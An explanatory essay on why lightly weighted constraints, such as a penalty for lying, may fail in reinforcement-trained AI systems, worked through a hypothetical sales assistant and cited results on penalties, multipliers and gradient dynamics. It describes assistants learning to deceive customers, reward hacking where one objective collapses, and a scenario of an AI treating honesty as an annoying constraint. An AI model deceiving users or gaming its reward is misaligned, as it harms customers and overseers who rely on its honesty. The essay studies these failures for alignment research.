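# Weakly Weighted Constraints in Reward-Trained AI Systems

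## What it means for a constraint to carry little weight

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, a grader scores the result, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers usually want such a system to do a task while respecting some limit, such as not deceiving anyone. Often most of the score comes from the task and only a little from the limit, and it is unclear whether the trained system will then respect the limit at all.

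Suppose a company trains a language model as a sales assistant for an online shop. The grader gives it 1 point if the conversation ends in a sale and subtracts *w* points for each lie it tells. The total is the *reward*. The assistant's *policy* is the rule by which it picks its next words, given the conversation so far. Here the policy is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. Each round of training runs a batch of conversations, scores them, estimates which small change to those numbers would raise the average reward most, and makes that change. This method is called *gradient ascent* because the gradient is the direction of steepest increase.

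Selling is the task. Not lying is a *side constraint*, a limit on how the assistant may do the task. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, draws nearly the same line between goals, which mostly concern consequences, and principles, which concern other properties of an action, such as whether it knowingly misleads someone. The number *w* is the *constraint weight*, and the reward for one conversation is

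reward = task reward − *w* × number of violations

Suppose an honest pitch closes 30 conversations in 100, and a pitch with one well-chosen lie closes 50. If *w* is 0.1, lying earns 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 per conversation and honesty earns 0.3, so lying is the better policy. If *w* is 0.25, lying earns only 0.25, and honesty is better. The lie adds 0.2 of task reward, so *w* must exceed 0.2 (the break-even weight) for honesty to be the better policy. A *w* of 0.25 is enough here, even though it is only a quarter of the value of a sale. If the lie won just five extra sales per hundred, a *w* of 0.1 would be enough. Whether a weight is "little" therefore depends much more on how much task reward breaking the constraint adds than on how *w* compares with the 1 point for a sale. If lies won no extra sales, the constraint would not even be *binding*, meaning that a policy trained on sales alone would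 earn no extra reward by breaking it.

### A price, a limit and a prohibition

In the formula above, lying lowers the total reward by a set amount. Combining several rewards into one number is called *scalarisation*, and *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) describes it as the common practice for language models with several objectives. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) gives the standard method as multiplying each reward by a prescribed weight, adding the results, and comparing answers on the total. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) uses the same method for agents that play Craftax, a survival game. The agent receives a penalty of 10 whenever it breaks an ethical rule, for instance by killing a harmless animal, and the paper varies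 the weight on that penalty from 0.1 to 10.

A designer can also state a limit and leave the price open. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated robot tasks for safety research, came with an example close to the sales assistant: a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and trips pay well enough, reckless driving may earn more than careful driving. The alternative is to choose an acceptable collision rate and let the training algorithm adjust the fine until the car meets it. The formal version is the *constrained Markov decision process*, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write as

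maximise *J*<sub>r</sub>(π) subject to *J*<sub>c</sub>(π) ≤ *d*

Here π is the policy, *J*<sub>r</sub> is its expected task reward, *J*<sub>c</sub> is its expected number of violations, and *d* is a threshold that a person chooses. For the sales assistant, *d* might be 0.01, which allows an average of one lie per hundred conversations.

Ray and his co-authors object to a fixed penalty for two reasons. First, nobody can check before training what level of safety a given penalty will produce. A penalty that is too small gives unsafe behaviour, and one that is too severe may stop the agent from learning anything. Second, a penalty that yields a safe policy at the end of training does not guarantee safe behaviour during it. The first objection still holds. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) reports that penalty methods need careful tuning, and that badly tuned ones give either overcautious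 policies or persistent violations.

The two forms are closely related, though. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) explains that a constrained problem multiplies the cost by a number λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*. If λ is fixed, the problem becomes an ordinary one with a penalised reward, which is the sales assistant's formula with λ in place of *w*. The difference is that the designer sets *w* in advance, whereas an algorithm adjusts λ, raising it while violations exceed the limit and lowering it afterwards. The limit also applies to an average, so an assistant that deceives one customer in a hundred stays within *d* = 0.01, however bad the deception. Singh and colleagues object to this feature, arguing that good conduct in one episode does not restore a creature harmed in another.

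An absolute rule allows no set number of violations, and no amount of reward can justify breaking it. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, proposes training AI systems with constraints that forbid certain acts whatever value they would produce. The formal model scores each act for duty and for value, and uses value only to break ties in duty. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a similar learner. It estimates future violations and future reward separately, narrows its options to those that do best on violations, and only then considers reward. The stated reason is that when reward has no upper bound, a penalty cannot guarantee that some very large reward won't make a violation worthwhile. Singh and colleagues also try ending the episode at the first violation. Strictly, this is still a trade-off, though it looks like an absolute rule, because the reward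 from a violation can outweigh the penalty plus whatever the rest of the episode would have earned.

Penalties and prohibitions differ most clearly in how they treat risk. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, gives a small counterexample to penalties. If a profitable act breaks the rule only with some small probability ε, a penalty of *M* reduces the expected reward by ε × *M*, so for any finite *M* there is an ε small enough to leave the act worth taking. Making *M* enormous degrades the reward signal numerically. But taking a tiny risk may not always be a mistake, and Barrington concedes that absolute rules handle such risks badly. A rule that forbids only acts certain to cause a violation would permit reckless gambles, while a rule against any risk of violation would forbid driving to the supermarket. It would also silence the sales assistant, since almost any claim about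 a product has some chance of misleading somebody. Barrington proposes rounding the expected breach of duty to the nearest unit, so that very small risks count as zero. That seems sensible, but it again requires somebody to choose a number.

Language-model training often adds another term to the reward, the *KL penalty*, which lowers the reward as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the model from before reinforcement learning. This penalty discourages lying even when *w* is tiny if the reference model seldom lies, but it helps preserve lying if the reference model lies freely.

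### Small, rare or unseen

A low value of *w* is the most visible cause of a weak constraint and the easiest to fix. In this case, the grader detects every lie but the penalty for each is small, so the designer can raise it.

Raising *w* has much less effect when the constraint rarely comes up. Suppose the assistant trains almost entirely on conversations about kettles, which it can sell without lying, and one conversation in ten thousand concerns a product with a defect worth hiding. Even a 100-point penalty for lying could have little influence on training, because it would almost never apply. Singh and colleagues measured a similar case in the game Craftax. One of their rules forbade killing hostile creatures from a distance, but an agent with no penalty broke it on only about 14 steps in a million. They had also fitted a small neural network to score whole episodes, using pairs of past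 episodes that they ranked by a rule of their own. No episode in the data violated this constraint more than once, so the network had no examples of repeated violations to learn from. It scored three violations *above* one (−21.9 against −26.2, at a high game score), and an agent trained on those scores lost about 1.5 points of return without becoming any safer. This is one learned scorer in one game, but the problem is unlikely to be specific to Craftax, because a fitted function can do almost anything where it has no data.

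Rarity can also preserve good behaviour. Kokotajlo points out that training has a finite number of steps, so it may never remove a principle that reduces reward only in very rare circumstances. An assistant that started out candid about defects might stay candid because candour never lowered its reward in training.

The remaining case is a grader that rarely detects violations. If *w* is 1 and the grader detects one lie in ten, the average penalty per lie is 0.1. This would have the same effect as a small coefficient if the grader missed lies at random, but real graders are more likely to miss particular kinds. A grader that checks prices but has no information about rival products will apply the full penalty to a lie about the price, and give full reward for a sale made by lying about a competitor. Multiplying *w* by ten then increases the penalty for the first lie but leaves the second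 unpenalized. Kokotajlo raises a version of this concern about honesty in general, that helpfulness may be easier to train because an overseer can usually tell whether an AI has finished its task but often cannot tell whether it was honest.

### Two opposed intuitions

If lies do occur and the grader catches them, the only remaining issue is that *w* is small. People tend to react to this case in one of two ways.

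On one view, a small weight is enough when obeying the constraint doesn't reduce reward from other sources. Suppose two policies sell equally well, but one of them lies. Their rewards differ only by the penalty for lying, so the honest policy scores higher whether that penalty is 1 or 0.001. A tenth of a point counts the same in the average reward whether it comes from honesty or from a sale. Kokotajlo gives the example of a chatbot trained to be both helpful and harmless. It can learn never to threaten to kill its users without lowering its helpfulness score, but refusing to assist unethical schemes may lower it. So we should expect some intended principles to stick and others not to, depending on how much following them reduces other rewards. An optimist might add that a highly skilled assistant will nearly always find an honest pitch that sells as well as a dishonest one. That may be true,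 but greater skill will also make the assistant better at lying.

On the other view, updates follow whichever term moves the reward most. The reward varies between conversations by the value of a whole sale, partly because some customers happen to be in a mood to buy, and this variation hides a difference of 0.1 for honesty. By the time sales level off, the policy may have settled into habits that depend on lying. AI 2027, the fictional scenario that Kokotajlo's forecast accompanies, describes a similar outcome. A company trains its AI mostly to succeed at difficult tasks, with a small portion of training aimed at honesty, and the resulting system treats everything besides its work as an "annoying constraint", much as a profit-minded chief executive treats regulation. AI 2027 presents this as a best guess, so it illustrates the view but isn't evidence for it.

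Lu and Jiang tried nine established ways of combining rewards and found that training often keeps improving the objectives that are easiest to optimise while the others get worse. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, accuracy at mathematics fell from its peak under nearly every method, while the answers became shorter and clearer. The effect depends heavily on the model, since on the slightly larger and newer Qwen3-1.7B, trained the same way, only the plain weighted sum showed it.

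This supports the worry that an objective can get lost, but it fits badly with the idea that the *main* objective always wins, since most people would call accuracy the main point of answering a mathematics question. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which rewards for brevity and correctness were combined without giving either priority, and the brevity reward climbed towards its maximum while correctness collapsed. According to *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026), lowering the weight of the secondary reward makes it override the primary one on a given answer less often, but cannot rule this out. How easily the policy can gain or lose a reward seems to matter at least as much as the reward's coefficient. The sales assistant could therefore fail in a way that the pessimistic intuition leaves out. Saying nothing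 about the products is a very easy way to avoid lying, and an assistant that learned to do this would make few sales.

The two intuitions are less contradictory than they look, because the optimistic one describes the best available policy and the pessimistic one describes the route that training takes. Evidence about weakly weighted constraints therefore has to answer separate questions:

1. Does the policy with the highest reward obey the constraint? For the sales assistant, this means comparing *w* with what a lie brings in.
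2. Does training reach that policy? It has a limited number of updates and noisy scores to work with, and it starts from whatever habits the model already has.
3. Does the obedience last outside training? The weight *w* is a number in the grader's formula, and the trained network need not contain any counterpart to it. Kokotajlo distinguishes an AI that balances two goals against each other everywhere from one that pursues one goal in some contexts and a different goal in others. Assistants of both kinds could earn the same reward in every training conversation and still treat a new sort of customer quite differently.

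## Theory of the end point: how large a weight must be

Suppose that training always finds the policy with the highest expected reward. No real training run does this, but the assumption lets us ask whether that policy obeys the constraint before asking whether training reaches it.

### The break-even rule

In the sales example, lying increases total reward only if the extra task reward it brings, the gain from violating, is greater than *w*. That gain is the difference in task reward between the best honest pitch the assistant can make and its best pitch with a lie, so the break-even weight depends on the assistant's skill. It falls if the assistant gets better at honest selling and rises if it gets better at lying, so a *w* that was large enough for one model may be too small for its successor.

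Suppose customers differ, with gains spread evenly between 0 (the lie makes no difference) and 1 (the customer buys only if lied to), and the assistant knows each customer's gain. The rule then applies to each customer separately. With *w* = 0.2, the best policy is to be honest with customers whose gain is below 0.2 and lie to the rest, so the penalty stops the least profitable fifth of the possible lies. Lying to everyone would bring 50 extra sales per hundred customers, and the lies that the penalty stops account for only 2 of them. Stopping 99% of the lies would require a *w* of 0.99.

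Real gains are unlikely to be spread so evenly. If most lies gained less than 0.05 and a few gained 0.9, a *w* of 0.2 would remove nearly all the lies, and the violation rate would look excellent. But the remaining lies might well be the worst ones, since a lie often gains a lot when the truth would have put the customer off.

The weight needed also depends on how well the policy can tell situations apart. An assistant that cannot distinguish its customers has to treat them all alike, so it compares *w* with the average gain of 0.5. It lies to everyone at *w* = 0.2 and to no one at *w* = 0.6. An assistant that can distinguish them would still lie at *w* = 0.6 to the 40% of customers with gains above 0.6. A weight that fully enforces a constraint on a less discerning policy may therefore enforce it only partly on a more discerning one. Singh and colleagues' agents in Craftax provide a test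 of the break-even rule, discussed with the other experiments on simulated agents.

A low weight can be correct. If 0.2 were a full measure of the harm a lie does, including harm to the customer, then lies with a gain above 0.2 would be worth telling by the developer's own standards. A low weight is a problem when *w* understates the harm, which seems likely whenever a developer picks it for convenience in training.

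### Multipliers and exact penalties

Suppose the developer instead limits lying to *d* = 0.01, or one lie per hundred conversations, and gains are again spread evenly. The best policy within this limit lies only to the 1% of customers for whom the gain from lying is above 0.99. The Lagrange multiplier λ is 0.99, which is both the gain from the most profitable lie that the limit rules out and the rate at which sales would rise if the developer relaxed the limit slightly. A fixed weight of 0.99 would have produced the same policy.

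*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves a general version of this. If rewards are bounded and at least one policy meets every limit with some margin (Slater's condition), the best task reward achievable within the limits equals the maximum of the weighted sum under well-chosen multipliers. Varying the weights or the limits traces out the same *Pareto front*, the set of policies that cannot do better on one objective without doing worse on another.

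This is a little surprising, because optimising over policies is not a convex problem, and in non-convex problems the two values can differ. The proof avoids this difficulty by representing each policy as how often it takes each action in each state. Expected reward and expected violations are both weighted sums of these frequencies. Any mixture of two policies' frequencies can be achieved by a single policy, so the set of achievable frequencies is convex even though the original problem is not.

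The equivalence is of limited help to a developer because Ray and his colleagues' first objection to fixed penalties still applies. Paternain and colleagues add that finding the right weight can be as hard as solving the learning problem itself. Their extension to neural networks also weakens over long horizons. If a network can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε, the resulting frequencies are off by at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor that discounts each further step into the future. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 in the action probabilities gives a bound of 1, which guarantees very little.

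How large must a weight be to enforce a limit completely? That depends on the form of the penalty. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, analyse a penalty that charges only for the excess over the limit:

penalised reward = task reward − κ × max(0, violations − *d*)

They prove that when κ is greater than λ, the policies that maximise this penalised reward are exactly the solutions of the constrained problem, provided that the task reward is concave, the violation function is convex, and Slater's condition holds. Any policy that exceeds the limit has a lower penalised reward with weight κ than with weight λ. With weight λ, no policy scores higher than the constrained optimum, so with weight κ the violating policy must score below it. Optimisation theorists call such a penalty *exact*, and *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions*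 (2018) calls the smallest weight that works the "least exact penalty parameter", which is another name for the break-even weight. If a developer uses one weight for several constraints, it has to exceed the largest of their multipliers, as *A Path Algorithm for Constrained Estimation* (2011) sets out, so the constraint whose violation adds the most reward per unit determines the weight for all of them.

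The sales assistant's plain penalty of *w* per lie is an exact penalty for a limit of zero, because the number of lies can never be negative. Slater's condition fails because no policy can go below that limit, but comparing gains directly gives the same answer. If no lie gains more than 1, any *w* above 1 eliminates lying.

A *quadratic* penalty behaves differently. Suppose all customers have the same gain of 0.2, the assistant lies to a fraction *v* of them, and the grader subtracts *w* × *v*² instead of *w* × *v*. The best fraction is then 0.1/*w*, which means lying to 10% of customers when *w* is 1, 1% when *w* is 10, and 0.1% when *w* is 100. Raising the weight shrinks the violation but never removes it, because *v*² is almost flat near zero, so the first few lies add almost no penalty while each still gains 0.2. A worked example in *Constrained Optimization Algorithms*, a set of course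 notes, has the same pattern. The true solution puts two variables at 0, the multiplier is 1, and the quadratic penalty with weight ρ puts both variables at −1/(1 + 2ρ), which violates the constraint for every finite ρ. This is why the textbook method in MIT OpenCourseWare's *6.252 Nonlinear Programming* solves a series of problems with the weight rising towards infinity. Smooth penalties are easier to optimise, but a developer who chooses one should expect small violations to remain.

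### Outcomes that no fixed weight selects

So far, each desired outcome has had some weight that produces it. That isn't always so. Suppose the assistant has a third option, a half-truth, which the grader counts as half a lie:

| Pitch | Sales per conversation | Violations per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.30 | 0 |
| Half-truth | 0.36 | 0.5 |
| Lie | 0.50 | 1 |

The half-truth beats honesty only if *w* is below 0.12, and it beats the lie only if *w* is above 0.28. No weight satisfies both conditions, so a weighted sum never selects the half-truth.

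Each policy can be plotted as a point, with violations on the horizontal axis and sales on the vertical. Maximising sales minus *w* times violations means sliding a line of slope *w* upwards to the last point it touches. That point must be on the edge of the *convex hull*, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points. The half-truth is in a dent, below the straight line joining honesty to lying, so it is not the maximum for any value of *w*.

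An assistant can fill in the dent by choosing at random. If it tosses a coin between honesty and lying, it averages 0.40 sales and 0.5 violations, which is a better average result than the half-truth's 0.36 sales. It is less clear that the coin toss is better in practice, because a company could reasonably prefer giving everyone a half-truth to deceiving half its customers outright, and the averages don't reflect that preference.

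Randomising creates another difficulty, which appears in the honesty and lying example when every customer is alike and the limit is one lie per hundred conversations. The best policy within the limit lies to a random 1% of customers and sells to 30.2 in every hundred. The multiplier is 0.2. But if *w* is set to 0.2, every rate of lying, from never to always, earns exactly 0.3. Slightly above 0.2 the best policy never lies, and slightly below it the best policy always lies, so no fixed penalty per lie singles out the policy that lies 1% of the time.

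*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) shows that this problem is general. A problem with a single reward always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a constrained problem may not. In the paper's example, an agent starts on the left or the right. Staying on the right earns +1 in both task reward and constraint score, staying on the left earns 0 in both, and moving from left to right earns +1 in task reward but −1 in constraint score. The average constraint score must not fall below zero, and only the immediate reward counts. If the agent starts on the left three times in four, always moving from there breaks the limit, and never moving earns an average task reward of 0.25. Moving on one in three of those starts just meets the limit and earns 0.5. Adding the constraint score to the task reward with the correct multiplier, here 1, makes moving and staying equally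 good, so the combined reward does not determine how often the agent should move.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give a more practical case. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return. Choosing each permitted move with probability 1/2 solves the task. But for any fixed weighting of the rewards, at least one optimal policy always makes the same move from the base, so it never visits the other region.

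These examples are compatible with zero duality gap. The right multiplier gives the correct *value* of the constrained problem, but many of the policies that maximise the weighted sum may break the limit. Penalising only the excess over the limit avoids this. With κ = 0.25 and *d* = 0.01, the assistant's penalised reward rises until it lies to 1% of customers and falls after that, so the 1% policy is the only optimum. However, this penalty depends on the assistant's overall rate of lying, so a grader that scores one conversation at a time cannot compute it.

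The wider debate is about the *reward hypothesis*, Richard Sutton's proposal that maximising a single cumulative reward can capture everything we mean by goals and purposes. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to specify exactly what goals must be like for it to hold. For weakly weighted constraints, I think the sudden jump at the break-even weight matters more in practice than the randomising, since few developers want an assistant that lies to exactly 1% of customers.

 

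Szepesvári adds that randomising is hard to defend in many applications because people will ask why they got the bad outcome. When customers differ, the jumps happen at different weights, so the overall rate of lying changes smoothly as *w* rises.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

The KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from a reference model, smooths out the jump even when all customers are alike. Suppose the reference model lies with probability *q*, the trained policy lies with probability *p*, and the KL penalty has strength *b*. The total to maximise, leaving out a constant, is

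*p* × (gain − *w*) − *b* × [*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))]

Setting the slope with respect to *p* to zero and rearranging gives

odds of lying = reference odds × exp((gain − *w*)/*b*)

where the odds are the probability of lying divided by the probability of not lying. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, describes training on human feedback in similar terms, as an "exponential tilting" of an underlying distribution. The formula is exact for a choice between one honest answer and one lie. With many possible answers the same tilting applies to each of them.

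The break-even weight is the same under this formula, since the odds of lying rise if the gain exceeds *w* and fall if it doesn't. But *b* now determines how strongly the policy responds. The table shows the result for *w* = 0.05 and a reference model that lies 1% of the time.

| Gain from lying | Factor on the odds, *b* = 0.01 | Rate of lying, *b* = 0.01 | Factor on the odds, *b* = 0.1 | Rate of lying, *b* = 0.1 |
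|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0067 | 0.007% | 0.61 | 0.6% |
| 0.05 | 1 | 1% | 1 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 60% | 1.65 | 1.6% |

With *b* = 0.01, a weight of only 0.05 nearly eliminates lies that gain nothing, but lies that gain 0.1 still grow from 1% of conversations to 60%. With *b* = 0.1, the assistant mostly keeps the reference model's habits in both cases.

Even when obeying a constraint does not reduce reward, a positive weight does not have much effect until it is several times *b*. With *b* = 0.01, a *w* of 0.001 multiplies the odds of a useless lie by 0.90, so about nine-tenths of those lies remain.

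A developer can also solve the formula for the weight needed to bring lying down to a target rate, which is *w* = gain + *b* × ln(reference odds/target odds). For a gain of 0.1, *b* = 0.01, and a reduction from 1% to 0.01%, *w* is about 0.146. At the break-even weight of 0.1, the rate would stay at the reference model's 1%, and the extra 0.046 lowers it to the target. No finite weight brings the rate to zero unless the reference model's rate is already zero.

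### Diminishing returns and omitted objectives

A fixed penalty per lie is a linear term, and when all the terms are linear, the best policy puts all of a limited resource into its more valuable use. Suppose the assistant has one unit of effort to divide between promoting a product (*x*) and explaining its drawbacks (*y*). If the reward is *x* + 0.1*y*, moving any effort from *y* to *x* raises the reward, so the best policy doesn't explain the drawbacks at all.

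If the reward is √*x* + 0.1√*y* instead, the best policy gives *y* about 1% of the effort. At the optimum, a little more effort must add the same reward whether it goes to *x* or *y*. This requires √*y* = 0.1√*x*, so *y* is a hundredth of *x*. The square root is very steep near zero, so the first moments spent on drawbacks add more reward than the last moments spent on promotion, even at a tenth of the weight. The quadratic penalty, by contrast, is flat at full compliance, so it never quite produces full compliance.

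The share depends on the curves. With logarithms instead of square roots, *y* would get about 9%. A small share is enough for some constraints but not for others. One per cent of a long conversation may be plenty of time to mention a faulty plug, but a safety check that needs 5% of the effort is useless if it gets only 1%.

Leaving an objective out amounts to giving it a weight of zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) study this case in *Avoiding the Midas Touch*. In their model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world, and a robot optimises a *proxy*, a stand-in objective that includes only some of them. They prove in their first theorem that if the robot's optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value in that state. If one were not, the robot could lower it a little, use the room this frees to raise an attribute in the proxy, and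 score higher.

That alone need not cause serious harm. In the square-root example, dropping *y* from the objective reduces the true total only from about 1.005 to 1, because *y* cannot fall below zero and carried little weight. Their second theorem gives the condition for serious harm. Roughly, it requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Fully optimising the proxy then leaves the person's utility at or below any given level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Diminishing returns are one way to meet the condition. For instance, it holds if utility and the resource constraint are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, each attribute always uses at least some minimum of the resource, and the value gained per unit of resource shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows.

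The theorems depend most heavily on the assumption that all the attributes compete. The model's resource constraint tightens whenever any attribute increases, so reducing one always leaves room to increase another. In the terms used here, every constraint is binding. That seems right for effort, money or land, but much less obviously right for a rule such as not threatening customers, which an assistant can follow without giving up any sales. The theorems also assume that optimisation runs to completion, with no KL penalty keeping the robot near its starting point.

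One remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer is to have the robot hold every omitted attribute at its starting value. If the proxy matches the person's utility in all other respects, gains in the proxy are then real gains, but it is hard to protect attributes that nobody listed. Alternatively, the person can update the proxy or switch the robot off at regular intervals. Without further assumptions about how the robot behaves, though, the only way to guarantee against a loss is to switch it off immediately. If the robot never lowers an omitted attribute needlessly, and the proxy covers the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resource, any increase in the proxy also benefits the person, at least for small changes from the starting state.

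### Small rewards that add up

We also can't judge a weight's effect without knowing how often the reward or penalty applies. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) illustrates this with an example that has three states. An agent waits in a common state, which earns nothing, until it manages to move to an intermediate state, which carries a penalty of 1. From there it can move to the goal, which earns a large reward *M*, and then it returns to the common state. The best policy repeats this loop.

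Now suppose the designer mistakenly gives the intermediate state a reward of *M*/20, perhaps because it is a step towards the goal. Let *M* be 100 and the average wait 100 steps. A full loop takes about 102 steps and earns 105 points, or roughly 1 point per step. Staying in the intermediate state earns 5 points per step, so the best policy under the mistaken reward is to stay there permanently. Under the true reward, that policy loses 1 point per step, the worst possible result. With these numbers, any intermediate reward above about 1% of *M* would trap the agent.

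Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing any amount, however small, of the value of reaching a state into its reward causes the failure, provided that *M* is large enough and the wait is long enough. The theorem covers only this three-state example, but they expect similar trouble wherever the agent can seldom revisit the most rewarding states and can easily stay in states that lead to them. Van Roy's Stanford lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), give an example from the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Researchers fitted a reward function to people's choices between short clips of play, then trained an agent on it. The agent stopped at the top of a ladder that the player has to climb to reach a key.

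The same arithmetic applies to side constraints. Suppose one lie wins a subscription that adds 0.02 to the reward every month for two years. The lie adds 0.48 in total, so a single penalty of 0.25 is too small, even though it is more than twelve times the monthly gain. Repetition can also strengthen a weak penalty. If the grader subtracts 0.02 for each message that leaves a false claim uncorrected, the penalties total 0.48 after 24 such messages, which outweighs a one-off gain of 0.2.

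Rewarding compliance is riskier than penalising violations because small rewards can add up to more than the main reward. Suppose the developer replaces the penalty with a reward of 0.02 points for each true statement. A sale is still worth 1 point, but it ends the conversation. If a patient customer will listen to 500 true statements about kettles, the assistant can earn 10 points by talking, so the best policy is to delay the sale for as long as possible.

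## Theory of the path: how gradient updates treat a small reward term

The best policy under a given reward may be honest, but training doesn't reach it in one step. Each update depends on the answers the model currently gives, which may include neither the best honest pitch nor the best lie.

### The covariance law

Lu and Jiang study a single small update. For one prompt, the new policy is the one that maximises

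average score − (1/η) × KL divergence from the current policy

The score is the combined reward, and the *step size* η controls how far one update can go. This is the KL-penalty problem again, with the current policy as the reference model and 1/η as the strength of the penalty. The solution is therefore the same exponential tilting, which multiplies each answer's probability by exp(η × score) and rescales. When η is small, exp(η × score) is close to 1 + η × score, so the new probability of an answer is roughly

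old probability × [1 + η × (score − average score)]

Answers that score above average become more likely and the rest become less likely. To find how this changes the average of some other quantity, such as the number of lies, multiply each answer's change in probability by that quantity and add up the results. The sum is

change in the average ≈ η × covariance of the quantity with the score

An objective improves if its covariance with the overall score is positive, meaning that answers that do well on it also tend to score well overall. A lightly weighted objective contributes little to that score, so whether it improves depends mostly on how it correlates with the more heavily weighted ones.

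For a yes-or-no violation the covariance has a simple form. Let *p* be the share of current answers that contain a lie, and let *D* be the average task reward of the lying answers minus that of the honest ones. The covariance of lying with the score is

*p* × (1 − *p*) × (*D* − *w*)

so lies become rarer only if *w* exceeds *D*. This resembles the break-even rule, but the gain from violating compares the best honest pitch with the best lying one, while *D* compares the *average* honest and lying answers that the assistant gives at this point in training.

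The law is first-order: it omits terms proportional to η² and gives the right direction only for a small enough step. Lu and Jiang also assume that the objective is bounded and that the average of exp(η × score) is finite, which is true of any bounded score. Because the law averages over prompts, lies about one product could increase while lies overall decrease.

The least realistic assumption is that an update can set the probability of each answer separately, since each parameter of a real network affects many answers. Lu and Jiang derive the same formula for *natural gradient* updates, which measure step size by the change in probabilities, but again only when each answer has its own parameter. Many training methods *clip* their updates, ignoring any part that would move a probability too far. Lu and Jiang show that a guarantee of improvement still holds with clipping if the ignored part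 is small.

### When the trend reverses

Lu and Jiang point out that *D* can cross *w* during training because *D* depends on the current answers. It can cross in either direction, as two hypothetical assistants illustrate.

Assistant A's lies have no effect on sales, but they tend to occur in its warmer pitches. Warm pitches make a sale 50% of the time and flat ones 30%, with or without a lie. At the start, 10% of pitches contain a lie, and 80% of the lying pitches are warm, compared with 20% of the honest ones. *D* is therefore 0.12. The weight *w* is 0.05.

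Assistant B's honest pitches close 30% of conversations, its clumsy lies 20%, and its skilled lies 50%. It starts with 80% honest pitches, 19% clumsy lies and 1% skilled ones, so *D* is −0.085, and *w* is 0.1. Applying the exact update with a step size of 1 gives these rates of lying:

| Updates | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 20% |
| 12 | 15.5% | 5.9% |
| 30 | 8.9% | 20% |
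| 50 | 3.5% | 65% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 99.6% |

Assistant A lies more at first because training favours warm pitches, and most of its lies come in warm pitches. Once nearly all its pitches are warm, *D* falls to zero and the small penalty starts to reduce lying. Assistant B lies less at first because its typical lie is unskilled. Its skilled lies earn 0.2 more than honesty, twice the penalty, but they are too rare to affect the average until training has made them common. A developer who checked after 12 updates would see lying down by more than two-thirds in assistant B and up by half in assistant A, and would probably worry about A, even though B's lying is the one that later increases.

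### How long a small weight takes

If the assistant has just one honest answer and one lying answer, the update changes the log-odds of lying, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by exactly

η × (gain − *w*)

A rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a rate of 1% has log-odds of about −4.6. If lying gains nothing and the step size is 1, reducing the rate of lying from 50% to 1% takes about 460 updates at *w* = 0.01 and about 5 at *w* = 1. A run that stopped after 100 updates at *w* = 0.01 would leave the assistant lying in 27% of conversations. In the same run, a sales technique that adds 0.2 to the reward would go from 50% to 99% in about 23 updates.

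After *t* updates, the odds of lying are the starting odds multiplied by exp(*t*η × (gain − *w*)). The optimum under a KL penalty of strength *b* has the same odds when *b* = 1/(*t*η), so a short training run preserves the model's original behavior as a KL penalty does. For example, stopping after 100 updates with η = 1 gives the same policy as training to completion with *b* = 0.01.

### Why rare violations are slow to disappear

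Ordinary gradient ascent is slower than this. A *softmax* policy gives each answer an adjustable number, its *logit*, and turns the logits into probabilities. In Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, the gradient update for each logit is

change in logit = step size × probability of the answer × advantage

where the *advantage* is how much better the answer scores than the current average. The difference from the KL-regularised update is the factor of probability. For one honest and one lying answer, it makes the log-odds of lying change by 2*p*(1 − *p*) × η × (gain − *w*). When the assistant lies 1% of the time, that is about a fiftieth of the earlier speed. With lies that gain nothing and a step size of 1, the approximate numbers of updates are:

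| Update | *w* | From 50% to 1% | From 50% to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-regularised | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| KL-regularised | 0.01 | 460 | 690 |
| Ordinary gradient | 1 | 54 | 510 |
| Ordinary gradient | 0.01 | 5,400 | 51,000 |

Under the ordinary gradient, each tenfold reduction in lying takes roughly ten times as long as the one before. Mei and colleagues prove the general result that the gap from the best possible reward shrinks in proportion to 1/*t* and no faster. Adding a bonus for randomness (entropy regularisation) makes convergence exponential, but the resulting policy remains partly random and so still lies sometimes.

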